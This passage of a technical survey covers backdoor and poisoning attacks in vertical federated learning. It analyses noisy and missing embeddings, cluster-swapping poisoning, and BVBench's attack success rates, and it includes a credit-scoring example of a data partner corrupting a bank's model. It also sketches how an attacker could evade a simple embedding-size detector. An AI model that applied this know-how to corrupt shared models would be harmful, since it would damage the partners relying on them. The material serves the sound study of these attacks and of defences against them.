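| Attacked samples on MNIST or CIFAR-10 | 100 of 10,000 | 2,500 of 10,000 |
| Attacked samples on NUS-WIDE | 400 of 40,000 | 10,000 of 40,000 |

VFLAIR's description of the noise mentions only "samples", which could mean features or embeddings. The table follows the paper VFLAIR cites for the attack, *Mutual Information Regularization for Vertical Federated Learning* (Zou, Liu and Zhang, 2023), whose formula adds the noise to the features.

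The 2 in $N(0, 2)$ normally stands for the variance, which makes the standard deviation about 1.4, though some authors put the standard deviation there instead. Either way, the noise is large compared with the features, which VFLAIR scales to lie between 0 and 1. With a variance of 2, nearly half of the pixels in the attacker's part of an MNIST image change by more than the whole distance from black to white, so nobody could recognise the digit from that part.

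### What noise and silence do to one prediction

Suppose the bank and the shop use aggVFL with two classes, "repaid" and "defaulted". For one applicant, the bank's logits are $(2.0, 0.5)$ and the shop's are $(1.0, 0.2)$. The sum is $(3.0, 0.7)$, and softmax turns this into a probability of 0.91 for "repaid".

If the shop withholds its embedding, only the bank's $(2.0, 0.5)$ remains. The probability of "repaid" falls to 0.82, so the model is less confident but makes the same prediction. If the shop sends its embedding but noise in its data changes the sum by $(-2.5, +0.5)$, to $(0.5, 1.2)$, the probability drops to 0.33 and the bank rejects the applicant.

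With two classes, only the difference between the scores matters. The bank contributes a margin of 1.5 in favour of "repaid" and the shop contributes 0.8. If the shop stays silent, it removes only its own 0.8, so the prediction changes only when the bank's data alone would point the other way. Noise is not limited in this way, and in the example it moved the margin by $-3.0$, enough to outweigh the total of 2.3.

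Noise is undirected, though. A change of $(+2.5, -0.5)$ would have been just as likely, and it would have made a correct prediction more confident. How often noise does harm depends on the bottom model. Take a linear one, in which feature $f$ affects the two scores through weights $w_{1f}$ and $w_{2f}$. If each feature receives independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the margin changes by a random amount with variance

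$$\sigma^2 \sum_f (w_{1f} - w_{2f})^2$$

Half an MNIST image has 392 pixels. With $\sigma^2 = 2$ and a weight difference of 0.1 at every pixel, the noise in the margin between two classes has a standard deviation of 2.8 and overturns a margin of 2.3 about one time in five. If the weight differences are three times as large, it overturns the same margin about two times in five. So noise does most harm when the bottom model responds strongly to its features. With two classes the rate can't exceed one half, but with ten classes very strong noise makes the prediction nearly random and therefore usually wrong.

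The shop can do harm by sending nothing when its features carry most of the information. Suppose the bank's logits are $(0.2, 0.5)$ and the shop's are $(2.0, 0.3)$. Their sum is $(2.2, 0.8)$, and the model predicts repayment. Without the shop, it predicts default. Some experiments in earlier sections used an active party that held labels but no features. If such a party has only one passive partner and that partner withholds an embedding, the sum is zero and softmax gives every class the same probability.

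A shop can also choose when not to respond. Suppose the bank's logits for a friend of the shop's owner are $(0.8, 0.5)$ and the shop's are $(-1.0, 1.0)$, because the friend has a long record of unpaid invoices. The sum, $(-0.2, 1.5)$, leads to a rejection. If the shop doesn't respond, the bank uses only its own data and approves the loan. This is a targeted attack that uses only missing features, and the shop can claim the network failed. VFLAIR doesn't measure this attack, since its attacker withholds embeddings at random.

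### How much damage the benchmark found

Zou and colleagues measure both attacks by subtracting the model's accuracy on the attacked samples from its accuracy on all samples. For missing features the gap was below 0.1, and they call the attack "quite weak". The overall figure includes the attacked samples, which are a quarter of the total, so a gap of 0.1 means that withholding an embedding lowered accuracy on those samples by about 13 percentage points. Accuracy over the whole test set therefore fell by about three points at most.

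The paper shows the noisy-sample results as points on graphs and doesn't print the numbers. It does print a score that averages the two attacks under each defence, and this allows a rough estimate. The weakest defences hardly change the system. If they cost no accuracy, their scores imply a noisy-sample gap of roughly 60 to 80 percentage points on MNIST and 55 to 75 on NUS-WIDE. On CIFAR-10 the gap was probably below 40 points. The bottom model there was a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring pixels and may therefore cancel out some of the noise. (VFLAIR's main text says that "NS" poses a great threat, but this abbreviation stands for norm-based scoring, a form of label inference.)

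A noisy embedding is therefore much more harmful than a missing one, at least on MNIST and NUS-WIDE. Missing embeddings may still have caused more errors in total, because the attacker added noise to so few samples. On MNIST, 100 noisy images led to perhaps 60 to 80 additional errors, while 2,500 missing embeddings could have caused up to about 330. A noisy-sample attack of this size can lower overall accuracy by at most one point, so a bank that watches only that figure would struggle to notice it.

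The small effect of missing features is also partly due to how the benchmark divided the data. The active party held half of every image in MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 634 image features in NUS-WIDE, so it could classify many samples without help. The gap, which was below 0.1 here, may be larger for a bank that depends on its partner for most of its information.

### Why these attacks have the name "backdoor"

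The origin of the two attacks is unclear. VFLAIR credits the missing-feature attack to *RVFR* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2021), which describes a defence that reconstructs corrupted embeddings. Zou, Liu and Zhang credit both attacks to the same paper. But its workshop version defines neither. It considers a backdoor planted by gradient replacement, and an attack that sends false embeddings at prediction time to obtain a chosen class. The citations may refer to another version.

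Noise and withholding both fit the model of Liu, Xie and colleagues, in which a corrupted message is the true embedding plus an arbitrary error in the attacker's part of the combined vector. Noise is a random error, and withholding is an error equal to the negative of the embedding, which leaves zero.

The explicit definitions, and the reason for the name, are in the 2023 paper. Zou, Liu and Zhang describe all three attacks (label replacement, noise and missing features) with one objective. Let $H^a_i$ be the active party's embedding for sample $i$, $H^{p\prime}_i$ the attacker's possibly altered embedding and $F$ the top model. The attacker wants to minimise

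$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(F(H^a_i, H^{p\prime}_i),\, y^f_i\big), \qquad y^f_i = \begin{cases} \tau & \text{triggered sample} \\ \text{any class except } y_i & \text{noisy or missing sample} \\ y_i & \text{all other samples} \end{cases}$$

On this view, a backdoor attacker wants wrong answers on the samples it has altered and right answers on the rest.

The objective describes what a noisy-sample attacker wants, but the attack does not minimise it. The attacker has no labels with which to compute this loss, and adding random numbers involves no optimisation. If the attack happens during training, the bank trains on the true labels of the altered samples, which works against the objective. The attack also has no trigger, because the noise is different every time. A missing embedding always looks the same, so it could in principle serve as a trigger, but the attacker does nothing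 to link it to an outcome. "Non-targeted attack" is therefore the more accurate name.

Both attacks have more in common with what distributed computing researchers call Byzantine behaviour, where a participant may send anything, for any reason. Tasneem (2026), in *Breaking Cross-View Associations*, uses "Byzantine poisoning" for attacks that corrupt training to lower the model's overall performance, and notes that they remain largely unexplored in vertical federated learning.

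Horizontal federated learning has many defences against Byzantine participants, but they don't transfer easily to the vertical setting. Horizontal participants send updates of the same kind, so a server can compare them and discard one that disagrees with the others. The bank in the credit example receives only one embedding based on purchase histories, so it has nothing similar to compare it with. Liu, Xie and colleagues likewise write that the vertical setting has "no clear redundancy among the agents".

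### Noise and silence during training

VFLAIR is inconsistent about when these attacks happen. The main text classes them as inference-time attacks that run separately from training, but an appendix on the software's design lists them with the training-time attacks. In the appendix on experimental settings, the passive party acts at inference time and the noise is added to test samples. This description is the most specific of the three, so the published results almost certainly concern attacks on a finished, honestly trained model. In the 2023 paper, however, embeddings go missing throughout training. The two versions are easy to confuse because both papers use the same noise level and the same shares of 1% and 25%.

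A shop that withholds embeddings during training changes what both parties' models learn. If the earlier applicant with logits $(2.0, 0.5)$ and $(1.0, 0.2)$ is now a training customer who repaid, the gradient is $(-0.09, 0.09)$ with both embeddings and $(-0.18, 0.18)$ without the shop's. The bank's bottom model therefore receives a correction twice as large and learns to classify this customer while relying less on the shop's embedding. The shop's bottom model learns nothing from this customer, because the zeros the shop sent do not depend on the model's weights.

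After many such batches, the joint model relies more on the bank's data. It loses some of the accuracy that the shop's data could have added, but works better when the shop sends nothing. Engineers sometimes want this trade-off. *Robust and IP-Protecting Vertical Federated Learning* (2023) proposes "Party-wise Dropout", which leaves out passive parties' contributions during training so that the model still works if one of them leaves. A shop that randomly withholds a quarter of its embeddings during training does something very similar for the bank, though with a different intention.

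A trainable top model can adapt further by learning to recognise a vector of zeros and rely on the bank's embedding instead. Zou, Liu and Zhang ran both attacks with a fixed softmax to keep them strong. When they added a trainable encoder and decoder on the active party's side, the missing-feature attack became weak even with the rest of their defence switched off.

Noise during training has a less predictable effect. In the example, the noise that turned the sum into $(0.5, 1.2)$ would produce a gradient of $(-0.67, 0.67)$, about seven times as large as the gradient without noise. If all samples resembled this one, the noisy 1% would account for about 7% of the total size of the gradients. But these gradients still push the bank's model towards the true label, and random noise on so few samples gives it no consistent false pattern to learn.

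### Swapping groups of customers

Tasneem shows how much more damage an attacker can do when its false data is consistent. In this experiment, the attacker systematically sends genuine embeddings under the wrong IDs.

The attacker first sorts its samples into groups that match the labels as closely as possible. To do this, it trains its own encoder with a small set of labelled samples and SimCLR, which teaches a network to give similar embeddings to altered copies of the same input. It then clusters the embeddings. The clusters agreed with the true labels for 87% of samples on MNIST, 72% on Fashion-MNIST and 87% on UCI-HAR, a dataset of human movements recorded by smartphones.

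For each cluster, the attacker then finds the cluster farthest from it. When the server asks for an embedding from one cluster, the attacker sends one from the cluster farthest away. In the credit example, the shop would send a typical defaulter's embedding whenever the bank trains on a good payer, and vice versa. The bank's labels are correct, so its top model learns that embeddings typical of defaulters indicate repayment.

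Once training is over, the shop sends correct embeddings, and the bank's model reads them backwards. On MNIST, the damage depended heavily on how the attacker chose its substitutes:

| Substitute embedding during training | Accuracy on MNIST |
|---|---|
| From a random sample | 88.7% |
| From another cluster, in rotation | 76.0% |
| From a random cluster | 71.7% |
| From the most distant cluster | 46.0% |

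Random samples did the least harm, probably because their embeddings had no stable relation to the labels, so the server learned to ignore them and rely on the honest party. Swapping whole clusters gives the server a stable relation to learn. In the main experiment, the strongest version reduced accuracy to 42.3% on MNIST, 45.7% on Fashion-MNIST and 65.6% on UCI-HAR.

The paper doesn't report the same system's accuracy without an attack, so the exact drop in accuracy is unknown. VFLAIR's two-party systems reached about 97% on MNIST with different models. If Tasneem's system could do about as well, the attack lowered its accuracy by around 50 percentage points. The experiments involved only two parties, and more honest parties would probably limit the damage.

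This attack also requires far more knowledge than sending noise or sending nothing. With labels for 0.5% of the samples, the attacker reduced MNIST accuracy to 78.2%, and with labels for 10%, to 31.1%. For the full training set of 60,000 images, these shares are 300 and 6,000 labels, whereas some of the targeted backdoors needed only one.

The label-replacement backdoor of 2021 used a similar swap, but only for triggered samples. Here the swap covers entire classes, and its timing makes it hard to investigate. The shop is sending the right embeddings by the time the predictions go wrong, so the audit of predictions that Huang and colleagues propose would find nothing wrong with them. The shop could probably also pass an acceptance test by continuing to swap while the bank evaluated the new model. The embeddings would fit what the top model had learned, and accuracy would collapse only after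 the shop stopped swapping. Tasneem did not try this, but it follows from how the attack works.

### When features go missing by accident

Missing features are a routine problem even when every party is honest. VFLAIR's definition of missing features covers unstable networks as well as deliberate withholding. Many of the bank's applicants will never have bought anything from the shop, so the shop will have no data on them. Valdeira, Wang and Chi (2025) note in *Vertical Federated Learning with Missing Features During Training and Inference* that standard methods assume every party has data on every sample, which rarely holds in practice. Yao, Xu and Li (2025) add in *X-VFL* that these methods also need all parties to take part in each prediction.

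Accidental losses can be much larger than the 25% in VFLAIR's attack. Valdeira and colleagues divided the features of CIFAR-100 into four blocks, each available with probability one half. Only one sample in sixteen then has all four blocks, and a system that requires complete data cannot use the rest. Their method, which can train and predict with any combination of blocks, improved accuracy by 19.3% over earlier methods. The improvement was still 9.5% when no features were missing, so only part of it comes from handling missing features.

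A party may also leave for good. *Robust and IP-Protecting Vertical Federated Learning* reports a substantial drop in performance when a passive party quits unexpectedly. On CIFAR-10, Party-wise Dropout improved accuracy after a party left by more than 8%, which suggests that the ordinary model had lost at least that much. This is roughly consistent with VFLAIR's result for individual missing embeddings, but a permanent departure affects every prediction. The shop therefore has some bargaining power even without an attack, because it can threaten to leave.

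The pattern of the gaps matters as well as their number. *Deep Latent Variable Model based Vertical Federated Learning with Flexible Alignment* (2025) treats samples that the parties can't match as a missing-data problem. Its experiments cover 168 configurations, combining four datasets with six patterns of missing data in training and seven in testing. Statisticians distinguish data that go missing purely by chance from data whose absence depends on their content. VFLAIR's attacker withholds embeddings at random, as a faulty network might. A shop that withholds data only on people with unpaid invoices creates gaps of the second kind, which a model trained to tolerate random gaps may handle badly.

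Some recent work treats faults and attacks together. *Mixture of Predefined Experts* (2026) presents a design for incomplete data that outperformed the method of Valdeira and colleagues on images and medical records, especially when much of the data was missing. The paper also describes the design as inherently robust to malicious or noisy participants, and it measures how much each party contributed to each prediction. *MARS-VFL* (2025) is a benchmark built from practical applications in which the parties hold naturally different features. It standardises tests of robustness, efficiency and security, which could make it easier to compare results that now come from separate experiments on artificially divided images.

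A bank can easily tell that an embedding is missing, but not why. If the shop's connection fails at random, applicants with missing embeddings should later default about as often as other applicants with similar bank records. A higher default rate would be a reason to look more closely at the shop, although it can also occur when the shop is honest, for instance if people with little money rarely shop there.

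## How success is measured, and what a common benchmark found

To judge an attack, researchers test the finished model on clean samples and on samples for which the attacker has altered its features or embedding. Let $y_i$ be the true label of sample $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction when every party sends an honest embedding, and $\tilde{y}_i$ the prediction when the attacker interferes. For a clean test set $D$, a set of attacked samples $D_{\text{atk}}$ and a target class $\tau$, main-task accuracy (MTA) and attack success rate (ASR) are

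$$\text{MTA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i], \qquad \text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{atk}}|}\sum_{i \in D_{\text{atk}}} \mathbf{1}[\tilde{y}_i = \tau]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If the bank's model classifies 7,900 of 10,000 ordinary applicants correctly, its main-task accuracy is 79%. If it puts 180 of 200 applicants with the gift card in the class "repaid on time", the attack success rate is 90%.

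Papers use different names for these measures. Xuan and colleagues call main-task accuracy "test accuracy rate", Bai and colleagues call it "clean data accuracy", and Zou and colleagues call it "main task performance". "Backdoor accuracy" usually means the attack success rate.

A targeted attack has to do well on both measures. If an attack damages the joint model so badly that it classifies everybody as "repaid on time", the attack success rate is 100%, but the bank would notice in its first test that the model no longer recognises defaulters. A high success rate is evidence of a working backdoor only if main-task accuracy stays close to that of the same system without an attack. In their survey, Liu and colleagues describe label replacement as an attack that achieves high backdoor accuracy while keeping main-task accuracy high.

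A non-targeted attack has no target class, so researchers measure how much accuracy it destroys. The gap that Zou and colleagues report for noisy samples and missing features is

$$\text{gap} = A_{\text{all}} - A_{\text{corrupted}}$$

If the attacker corrupts a share $q$ of the samples, and accuracy is $a$ on the untouched samples and $b$ on the corrupted ones, the gap is $(1-q)(a-b)$. With noise on 1% of the samples, the gap is almost the full loss $a-b$. If the attacker corrupts every sample, the gap is zero however bad the predictions are. To measure an attack like Tasneem's, which lowers accuracy across the whole test set, researchers have to compare the system with an unattacked one.

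### Scoring a defence

A defence should weaken the attack without making the model worse. Zou and colleagues combine the two aims in the defence capability score. Let $P$ be the attack's performance under the defence (the success rate for a targeted attack, the gap for a non-targeted one), $A$ the accuracy with the defence and $A^*$ the accuracy without it. The score is

$$\text{DCS} = \frac{1}{1 + \sqrt{(1-\beta)P^2 + \beta(A - A^*)^2}}$$

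The square root is a distance from the ideal defence, which stops the attack completely without reducing accuracy. The weight $\beta$ sets the relative importance of accuracy, and VFLAIR uses 0.5.

On CIFAR-10, VFLAIR's two-party aggVFL system has an accuracy of 0.79 without a defence. Suppose one defence keeps that accuracy but leaves the attack with a success rate of 0.9. The distance is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.9^2} \approx 0.64$, and the score is $1/1.64 \approx 0.61$. Suppose a second defence reduces the success rate to 0.2 and the accuracy to 0.75. The distance is then $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.2^2 + 0.5 \times 0.04^2} \approx 0.14$, and the score is 0.87.

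The scale is narrower than it looks, because a defence still scores $1/(1+\sqrt{0.5}) \approx 0.59$ when the attack succeeds every time and accuracy doesn't change. A defence that scores 0.61 therefore achieves almost nothing. The value 0.5858 appears many times in VFLAIR's tables, mostly for defences that failed completely against label inference with two classes.

The formula also ranks some defences oddly. A defence that reduces a ten-class model to random guessing leaves accuracy and attack success both at about 0.1 and scores 0.67, better than the 0.61 of the harmless but useless defence, although no bank would use the resulting model. Small accuracy losses barely change the score. In the example that scored 0.87, losing four points of accuracy lowered the score by only 0.002 but raised the share of wrong predictions from 21% to 25%.

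Scores for different kinds of attack aren't comparable either. Noise that reduces CIFAR-10 predictions to guessing produces a gap of about 0.68, so even an ineffective defence scores 0.67 against it. Zou and colleagues average the scores within each of four types of attack, then average the four results with equal weight. Two of the types, label inference and feature reconstruction, steal information, so half of the overall score doesn't measure whether a participant can corrupt the model's answers.

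Neither the attack success rate nor the defence capability score shows whether attacked samples get the correct label. Utility recovery measures this as the share of attacked samples that are labelled correctly once the defence is in place, and it should come close to main-task accuracy. Suppose 100 defaulters have the gift card, and a defence changes the model's prediction for all of them from "repaid on time" to "paid late". The attack success rate falls from 100% to zero, but utility recovery is also zero because all 100 predictions are still wrong.

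### Small test sets and lucky guesses

In 2021, Liu and colleagues tested label replacement on CIFAR with only 20 triggered images. If 18 of them were classified as the target class, the success rate would be 90%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 68% to 99%. An attack with a true success rate of 68% would still get 18 or more out of 20 about one time in forty. Their MNIST test used 100 triggered images, so 90 successes would give a narrower interval, from 82% to 95%. These intervals account only for the choice of test images. Retraining the model from different random weights can change the result by much more.

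An attack can also seem to work when it does nothing. Suppose researchers repeat an experiment once for each of $C$ target classes and count every test sample, including those already in the target class. If the trigger has no effect, the model puts each sample in the same class every time. That class is the target in exactly one of the $C$ experiments, so the average success rate is $1/C$, however accurate the model is. That is 5.6% for 18 classes, 10% for ten and 50% for two.

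The baseline is lower if researchers leave out samples that already belong to the target class. With $C$ classes and a model that recognises a share $r$ of each class on average, the baseline becomes $(1-r)/(C-1)$. With two classes and $r = 0.78$, an attack with no effect scores 22% instead of 50%. A success rate of 55% on a two-class dataset could therefore mean a substantial effect or almost none, depending on which samples the researchers counted.

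An average of $1/C$ doesn't prove that the trigger had no effect. The average is also $1/C$ if every triggered sample is assigned to the same class, whatever target the attacker chose. The attack then succeeds completely when that class is the target and fails for all other targets.

### How BVBench compares attacks

In August 2026, Zhao and colleagues presented BVBench, a benchmark that runs nine backdoor attacks and eight defences in the same system. Earlier results are hard to compare because researchers chose their own settings, with top models of one to four layers and learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1. More than half of the methods had no official code. By Zhao and colleagues' count, none of the papers behind these methods used data that different parties would naturally hold.

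BVBench trains every system for 50 epochs with the same optimiser and learning rate. Its top model joins the embeddings end to end and has two trainable layers, so all the results concern splitVFL. Zhao and colleagues mostly kept the attack settings from the original papers. Where these differed between datasets, they used the CIFAR-10 settings for every dataset. A real attacker would also find it hard to tune an attack, since attackers usually can't measure an attack's success during training. But a trigger designed for photographs may work poorly on a table of sensor readings, so some of these attacks could probably do better with other settings.

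Many real datasets have one very common class, so BVBench replaces plain accuracy with macro-F1. For each class, F1 combines precision (the share of samples placed in the class that belong there) with recall (the share of the class that the model finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all classes, each with equal weight. Suppose 90 of 100 borrowers repaid on time, five paid late and five defaulted. A model that always predicts "repaid on time" has an accuracy of 90%. Its F1 is 0.95 for that class and 0 for the other two, so its macro-F1 is only 0.32. BVBench also measures utility recovery with macro-F1, calculated on the attacked samples after the defence has acted.

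The next table describes the datasets. Its last two columns give the macro-F1 on clean samples, both without an attack and under whichever attack lowered it most.

| Dataset | Parties | Classes | Samples | No attack | Most damaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 2 | 10 | 60,000 | 76.5% | 71.5% |
| Satellite (satellite images) | 16 | 4 | 3,927 | 66.8% | 53.4% |
| KUHAR (human movements) | 2 | 18 | 20,750 | 62.9% | 12.4% |
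| PTB-XL (heart recordings) | 3 | 5 | 16,244 | 43.9% | 26.2% |
| Vehicle (vehicle sensor data) | 2 | 3 | 78,823 | 83.5% | 83.6% |
| NUS-WIDE (image features) | 5 | 2 | 269,648 | 78.4% | 78.0% |

CIFAR-10 is there only for comparison with earlier work, and the other five are the realistic datasets. None of them contains financial data.

### The attack results against chance

Five of the nine attacks are VILLAIN, HijackVFL, the two attacks called BadVFL, and the label-free attack by Shen and colleagues. Of the other four, BackSplitVFL, LMP and PMP put the trigger in the embedding, and BAEVFL puts it in the input.

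Zhao and colleagues' appendix defines the success rate as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{i \in D_c} \mathbf{1}[\tilde{y}_i = \tau]$$

where $D_c$ contains the test samples of class $c$. The sum over $c$ includes the target class, and the published figures are averages over all choices of target. The baseline for an attack with no effect is therefore $1/C$, which the first row of the next table shows. All figures are percentages.

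| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Satellite | KUHAR | PTB-XL | Vehicle | NUS-WIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect ($1/C$) | 10.0 | 25.0 | 5.6 | 20.0 | 33.3 | 50.0 |
| BackSplitVFL | 88.0 | 100.0 | 72.1 | 98.8 | 87.6 | 82.0 |
| LMP | 92.0 | 69.4 | 36.4 | 58.3 | 96.2 | 100.0 |
| PMP | 49.6 | 29.8 | 42.5 | 32.9 | 90.6 | 94.3 |
| BadVFL by Xuan and colleagues | 57.2 | 26.2 | 6.8 | 73.6 | 93.3 | 99.2 |
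| Label-free attack | 26.3 | 21.1 | 7.9 | 78.4 | 95.1 | 98.4 |
| HijackVFL | 64.1 | 38.9 | 7.8 | 28.8 | 89.6 | 96.3 |
| BAEVFL | 68.1 | 27.5 | 5.6 | 27.9 | 33.3 | 70.0 |
| VILLAIN | 10.0 | 15.1 | 0.0 | 26.3 | 40.9 | 55.3 |
| BadVFL by Naseri and colleagues | 15.5 | 7.9 | 5.3 | 20.4 | 36.6 | 49.9 |

VILLAIN's 55.3% on NUS-WIDE is only five points above chance. Relative to chance, BackSplitVFL's 72.1% on KUHAR is a stronger result than its 82.0% on NUS-WIDE, because it covers 70% of the distance from chance to complete success, compared with 64%.

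Of the 45 results on realistic datasets, 21 are below chance or less than ten points above it. A success rate below chance means the attack made the model less likely to choose the target class. This could happen if the attacker mostly poisoned samples from other classes.

However, 14 of the 45 results exceed 80%, and 12 of these are on Vehicle and NUS-WIDE. The label-free attack and the attack by Xuan and colleagues did much better on these two datasets than on CIFAR-10. The claim that attacks fail on realistic data is therefore too simple. Zhao and colleagues show that success on one dataset is a poor predictor of success on another. Of the five datasets, Vehicle and NUS-WIDE have both the fewest classes and the most samples, so the results can't show which of the two matters. A credit model also tends to have few classes and many customers, so the high success rates are more relevant to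 the bank than the low ones.

Zhao and colleagues also write that no attack performs strongly on every dataset. BackSplitVFL comes close, never falling below 72%, but it requires several labelled samples of the target class and lowered macro-F1 on Satellite by nearly ten points.

The attacks often damaged the model. Zhao and colleagues report macro-F1 losses of up to 13.4 points on Satellite, 50.5 on KUHAR and 17.8 on PTB-XL. On KUHAR, five of the nine attacks lowered macro-F1 by more than 20 points. Four of those five had success rates at most three points above chance, so they failed as backdoors but did the kind of harm a non-targeted attacker wants. The attacks did almost no damage on Vehicle and NUS-WIDE, which makes the successful ones there more worrying.

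### Why the results differ from the original papers

VILLAIN's success rate on CIFAR-10 is exactly chance level in BVBench, compared with 98.7% in the original paper. The choice of network probably isn't the main reason, because success on CIFAR-10 in the original experiments stayed above 95% with top models of three to seven layers and with five kinds of bottom model. But BVBench uses a different optimiser, a learning rate ten times smaller and embeddings with 512 entries, whereas Bai and colleagues used 64. A trigger that covers a fixed number of entries makes up a much smaller share of the longer embedding. The failure is so complete that part of the attack, such as the thresholds for label inference, may also have stopped working under the new settings.

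On CIFAR-10, the attack by Xuan and colleagues has a success rate of 57.2% in BVBench and 95.0% in the original paper. Their system trained for 200 epochs, four times as long as BVBench's. In their tests, hidden layers in the top model weakened the attack, so a lower success rate with BVBench's two-layer top model is not surprising.

The measure may explain the low figure for the attack by Naseri and colleagues. The attack aims at a single source class, but BVBench averages over all classes. An attack that turned every triggered image of one class into the target class and left the other images alone would score only about 20% on CIFAR-10. If BVBench kept the attack's single-source design, the 15.5% score could mean success on more than half of the images the attacker wanted to change. This doesn't explain the below-chance results on Satellite and KUHAR.

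### Target classes, unstable training and poor labels

Average success rates don't show how much the results differ between target classes. In Zhao and colleagues' Satellite results, almost every attack worked best when it targeted the most common class. The effect was stronger when the attacker planted a trigger for every class at once. BackSplitVFL then succeeded every time for the most common class and failed for all the others, although its average success rate had been 100% when it targeted one class at a time. A model that receives an unusual embedding may predict the class it has seen most often.

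Averages over target classes can therefore understate the danger to a bank. Most borrowers repay on time, so the class the shop wants for its friends is also the most common one. An attacker who needed a rare outcome would probably find the attack harder.

Success can also depend on when training ends. On Vehicle, BAEVFL's success rate fell from 100% to 0% between two consecutive epochs and returned to 100% two epochs later. Other random seeds gave different patterns. The active party decides when to stop training, so an attacker whose success fluctuates like this can't count on ending up with a working backdoor. BAEVFL's average on this dataset is 33.33%, as it would be if all triggered samples went to the same class whichever class the attacker targeted. The attack may therefore strongly affect predictions without letting the attacker choose the class.

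Zhao and colleagues tested how wrong labels affect the label-free attack by supplying it with labels of controlled quality. On datasets where the attack worked, such as Vehicle, a 20% reduction in label quality could lower the success rate by more than 25%. On Satellite, the attack failed even with perfect labels, so correct labels are not enough for it to succeed. The attack's own label inference worked well on Vehicle and poorly on Satellite and PTB-XL. Yet the attack had a 78.4% success rate on PTB-XL, which is hard to explain unless the trigger sometimes works despite many wrong labels.

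### More parties and more attackers

Zhao and colleagues varied the number of parties in the Satellite task from two to 16, so the attacker supplied from half to one sixteenth of the top model's input. The number of parties strongly affected success, but embedding triggers did better than input triggers in every setting. BackSplitVFL achieved its 100% on Satellite with 16 parties. A participant with a small share of the features can therefore still do harm, although VILLAIN became much weaker with 16 parties in the original paper.

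On NUS-WIDE, two attackers who aimed at the same class were much more successful than one attacker alone. When they aimed at different classes, they interfered with each other and both did worse. If the shop and a phone company independently tried to cheat the bank, one to get applicants approved and the other to get them rejected, their attacks might partly cancel out. If both wanted approvals, each would help the other even without any agreement, provided that the same applicants carried both triggers.

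### How visible the attacks are

BVBench includes a simple test for suspicious embeddings. It takes the size of the largest entry, $r(x)$, and compares it with the same party's embeddings from training. If $F(r)$ is the share of training embeddings whose largest entry is no bigger than $r$, the stealthiness score is

$$S(x) = \min\big(1,\; 2(1 - F(r(x)))\big)$$

An embedding of median size or below scores 1. One that is larger than 99% of the training embeddings scores 0.02.

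Zhao and colleagues measure how well this separates attacked samples from clean ones using ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked sample looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect separation. The value was close to 1.0 for effective attacks and about 0.6 to 0.7 for attacks with a success rate below 20%. The comparison can use separate reference values for each class, which requires labels, or one set for all classes. The two versions agreed closely, with a correlation of up to 0.98, so the bank could use the version without labels on new applicants whose outcome it doesn't know.

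VILLAIN and BackSplitVFL both limit the size of their triggers to avoid detection. BackSplitVFL keeps its embeddings within the largest values found among clean ones. Clean embeddings rarely reach those values, so a threshold that only 1% of them exceed is enough to detect the attack.

Near-perfect separation still leaves false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose the shop manipulates one application in a thousand, and the bank flags any embedding more unusual than 99% of honest ones. The bank would catch almost every manipulated application, but it would also flag about ten honest applications for every manipulated one. Reviewing about eleven cases per thousand is manageable for loans but difficult for card payments that need an instant decision.

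The attacks' designers also didn't know about this test, so they had no reason to avoid it. A shop that knew the bank was checking the largest entry could spread its change over many entries. The results show that existing attacks are easy to detect with a simple measure, but an attack designed to pass the test might be much harder to find.

### Can a participant know enough to attack?

Zhao and colleagues assume that a realistic attacker knows nothing about the task and has no labelled samples. Every published attack they examined needs at least some of this information, so they conclude that no existing attack is feasible.

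The conclusion follows if the premise is true, but most of BVBench's results can't test the premise, because Zhao and colleagues had to give the attackers the knowledge that the nine attacks require. They also report that success rates fall considerably without that knowledge. This drop shows how much the attacks depend on the knowledge, but not how often a real participant would lack it.

Several earlier papers consider a few labels easy to get. *Backdoor Attack on Vertical Federated Graph Neural Network Learning* (2024), which extends these attacks to data with links between records, suggests that an attacker could buy them. One to four samples of the target class were enough in its experiments, though it concedes that even this departs from the standard setting. *Is the Trigger Essential?* also assumes that labelled data can be bought or is publicly available. Others, including Chen and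 colleagues, were more doubtful even before BVBench. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2021 that a balanced set of labelled samples can be difficult or impossible to obtain, although their own backdoor requires at least one known sample of the target class. The two positions are compatible, since finding one customer who repaid a loan is much easier than finding several from every class.

The premise looks weak for the uses that Bai and colleagues name, credit evaluation and online advertising. A shop that helps a bank assess loans can ask an employee whether she repaid her own loan. A social media company that helps an advertiser predict purchases can have an employee buy the product. European data protection law also requires companies to process personal data for specified purposes, so a shop in the EU would normally know at least roughly what the bank wants to predict.

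Knowing one person's outcome helps only if that person is in the training data. An employee who takes out a loan after training has begun doesn't help with VILLAIN or label replacement, so the attacker has to plan ahead or find a past customer willing to share their outcome. The bank may also use classes that customers can't see, for example by sorting customers into five internal risk grades. The employee would then know that she repaid on time but not which grade she received.

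The premise is more convincing when the data provider deals with an intermediary and never learns who the client is, or when the labels are confidential medical diagnoses. Zhao and colleagues' main example, in which an insurer assesses applicants using data from a maker of wearable devices, falls in between. If the device maker knows that its client is an insurer, one of its employees can apply for a policy and get some idea of her risk class from the price. Otherwise, the device maker has little basis for inferring applicants' risk classes.

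The argument is stronger against attacks that need many labels or the model's output probabilities than against those that need only one label. It doesn't apply to noisy-sample or missing-feature attacks. A device maker that doesn't know what its client predicts can still ruin the predictions by sending random numbers.

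## Defences and what they cost

The bank can't inspect the shop's records or its bottom model, so every defence works on something the bank handles itself: the gradients it returns, the labels it trains on, its own top model, or the embeddings it receives. Most defences have a drawback, because anything that limits the shop's influence on the prediction also tends to make its data less useful.

### Adding noise to gradients

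Label inference and label replacement both rely on the gradients that the bank returns. The simplest defence is therefore for the bank to shorten any gradient that exceeds a set length and then add a random number to every entry.

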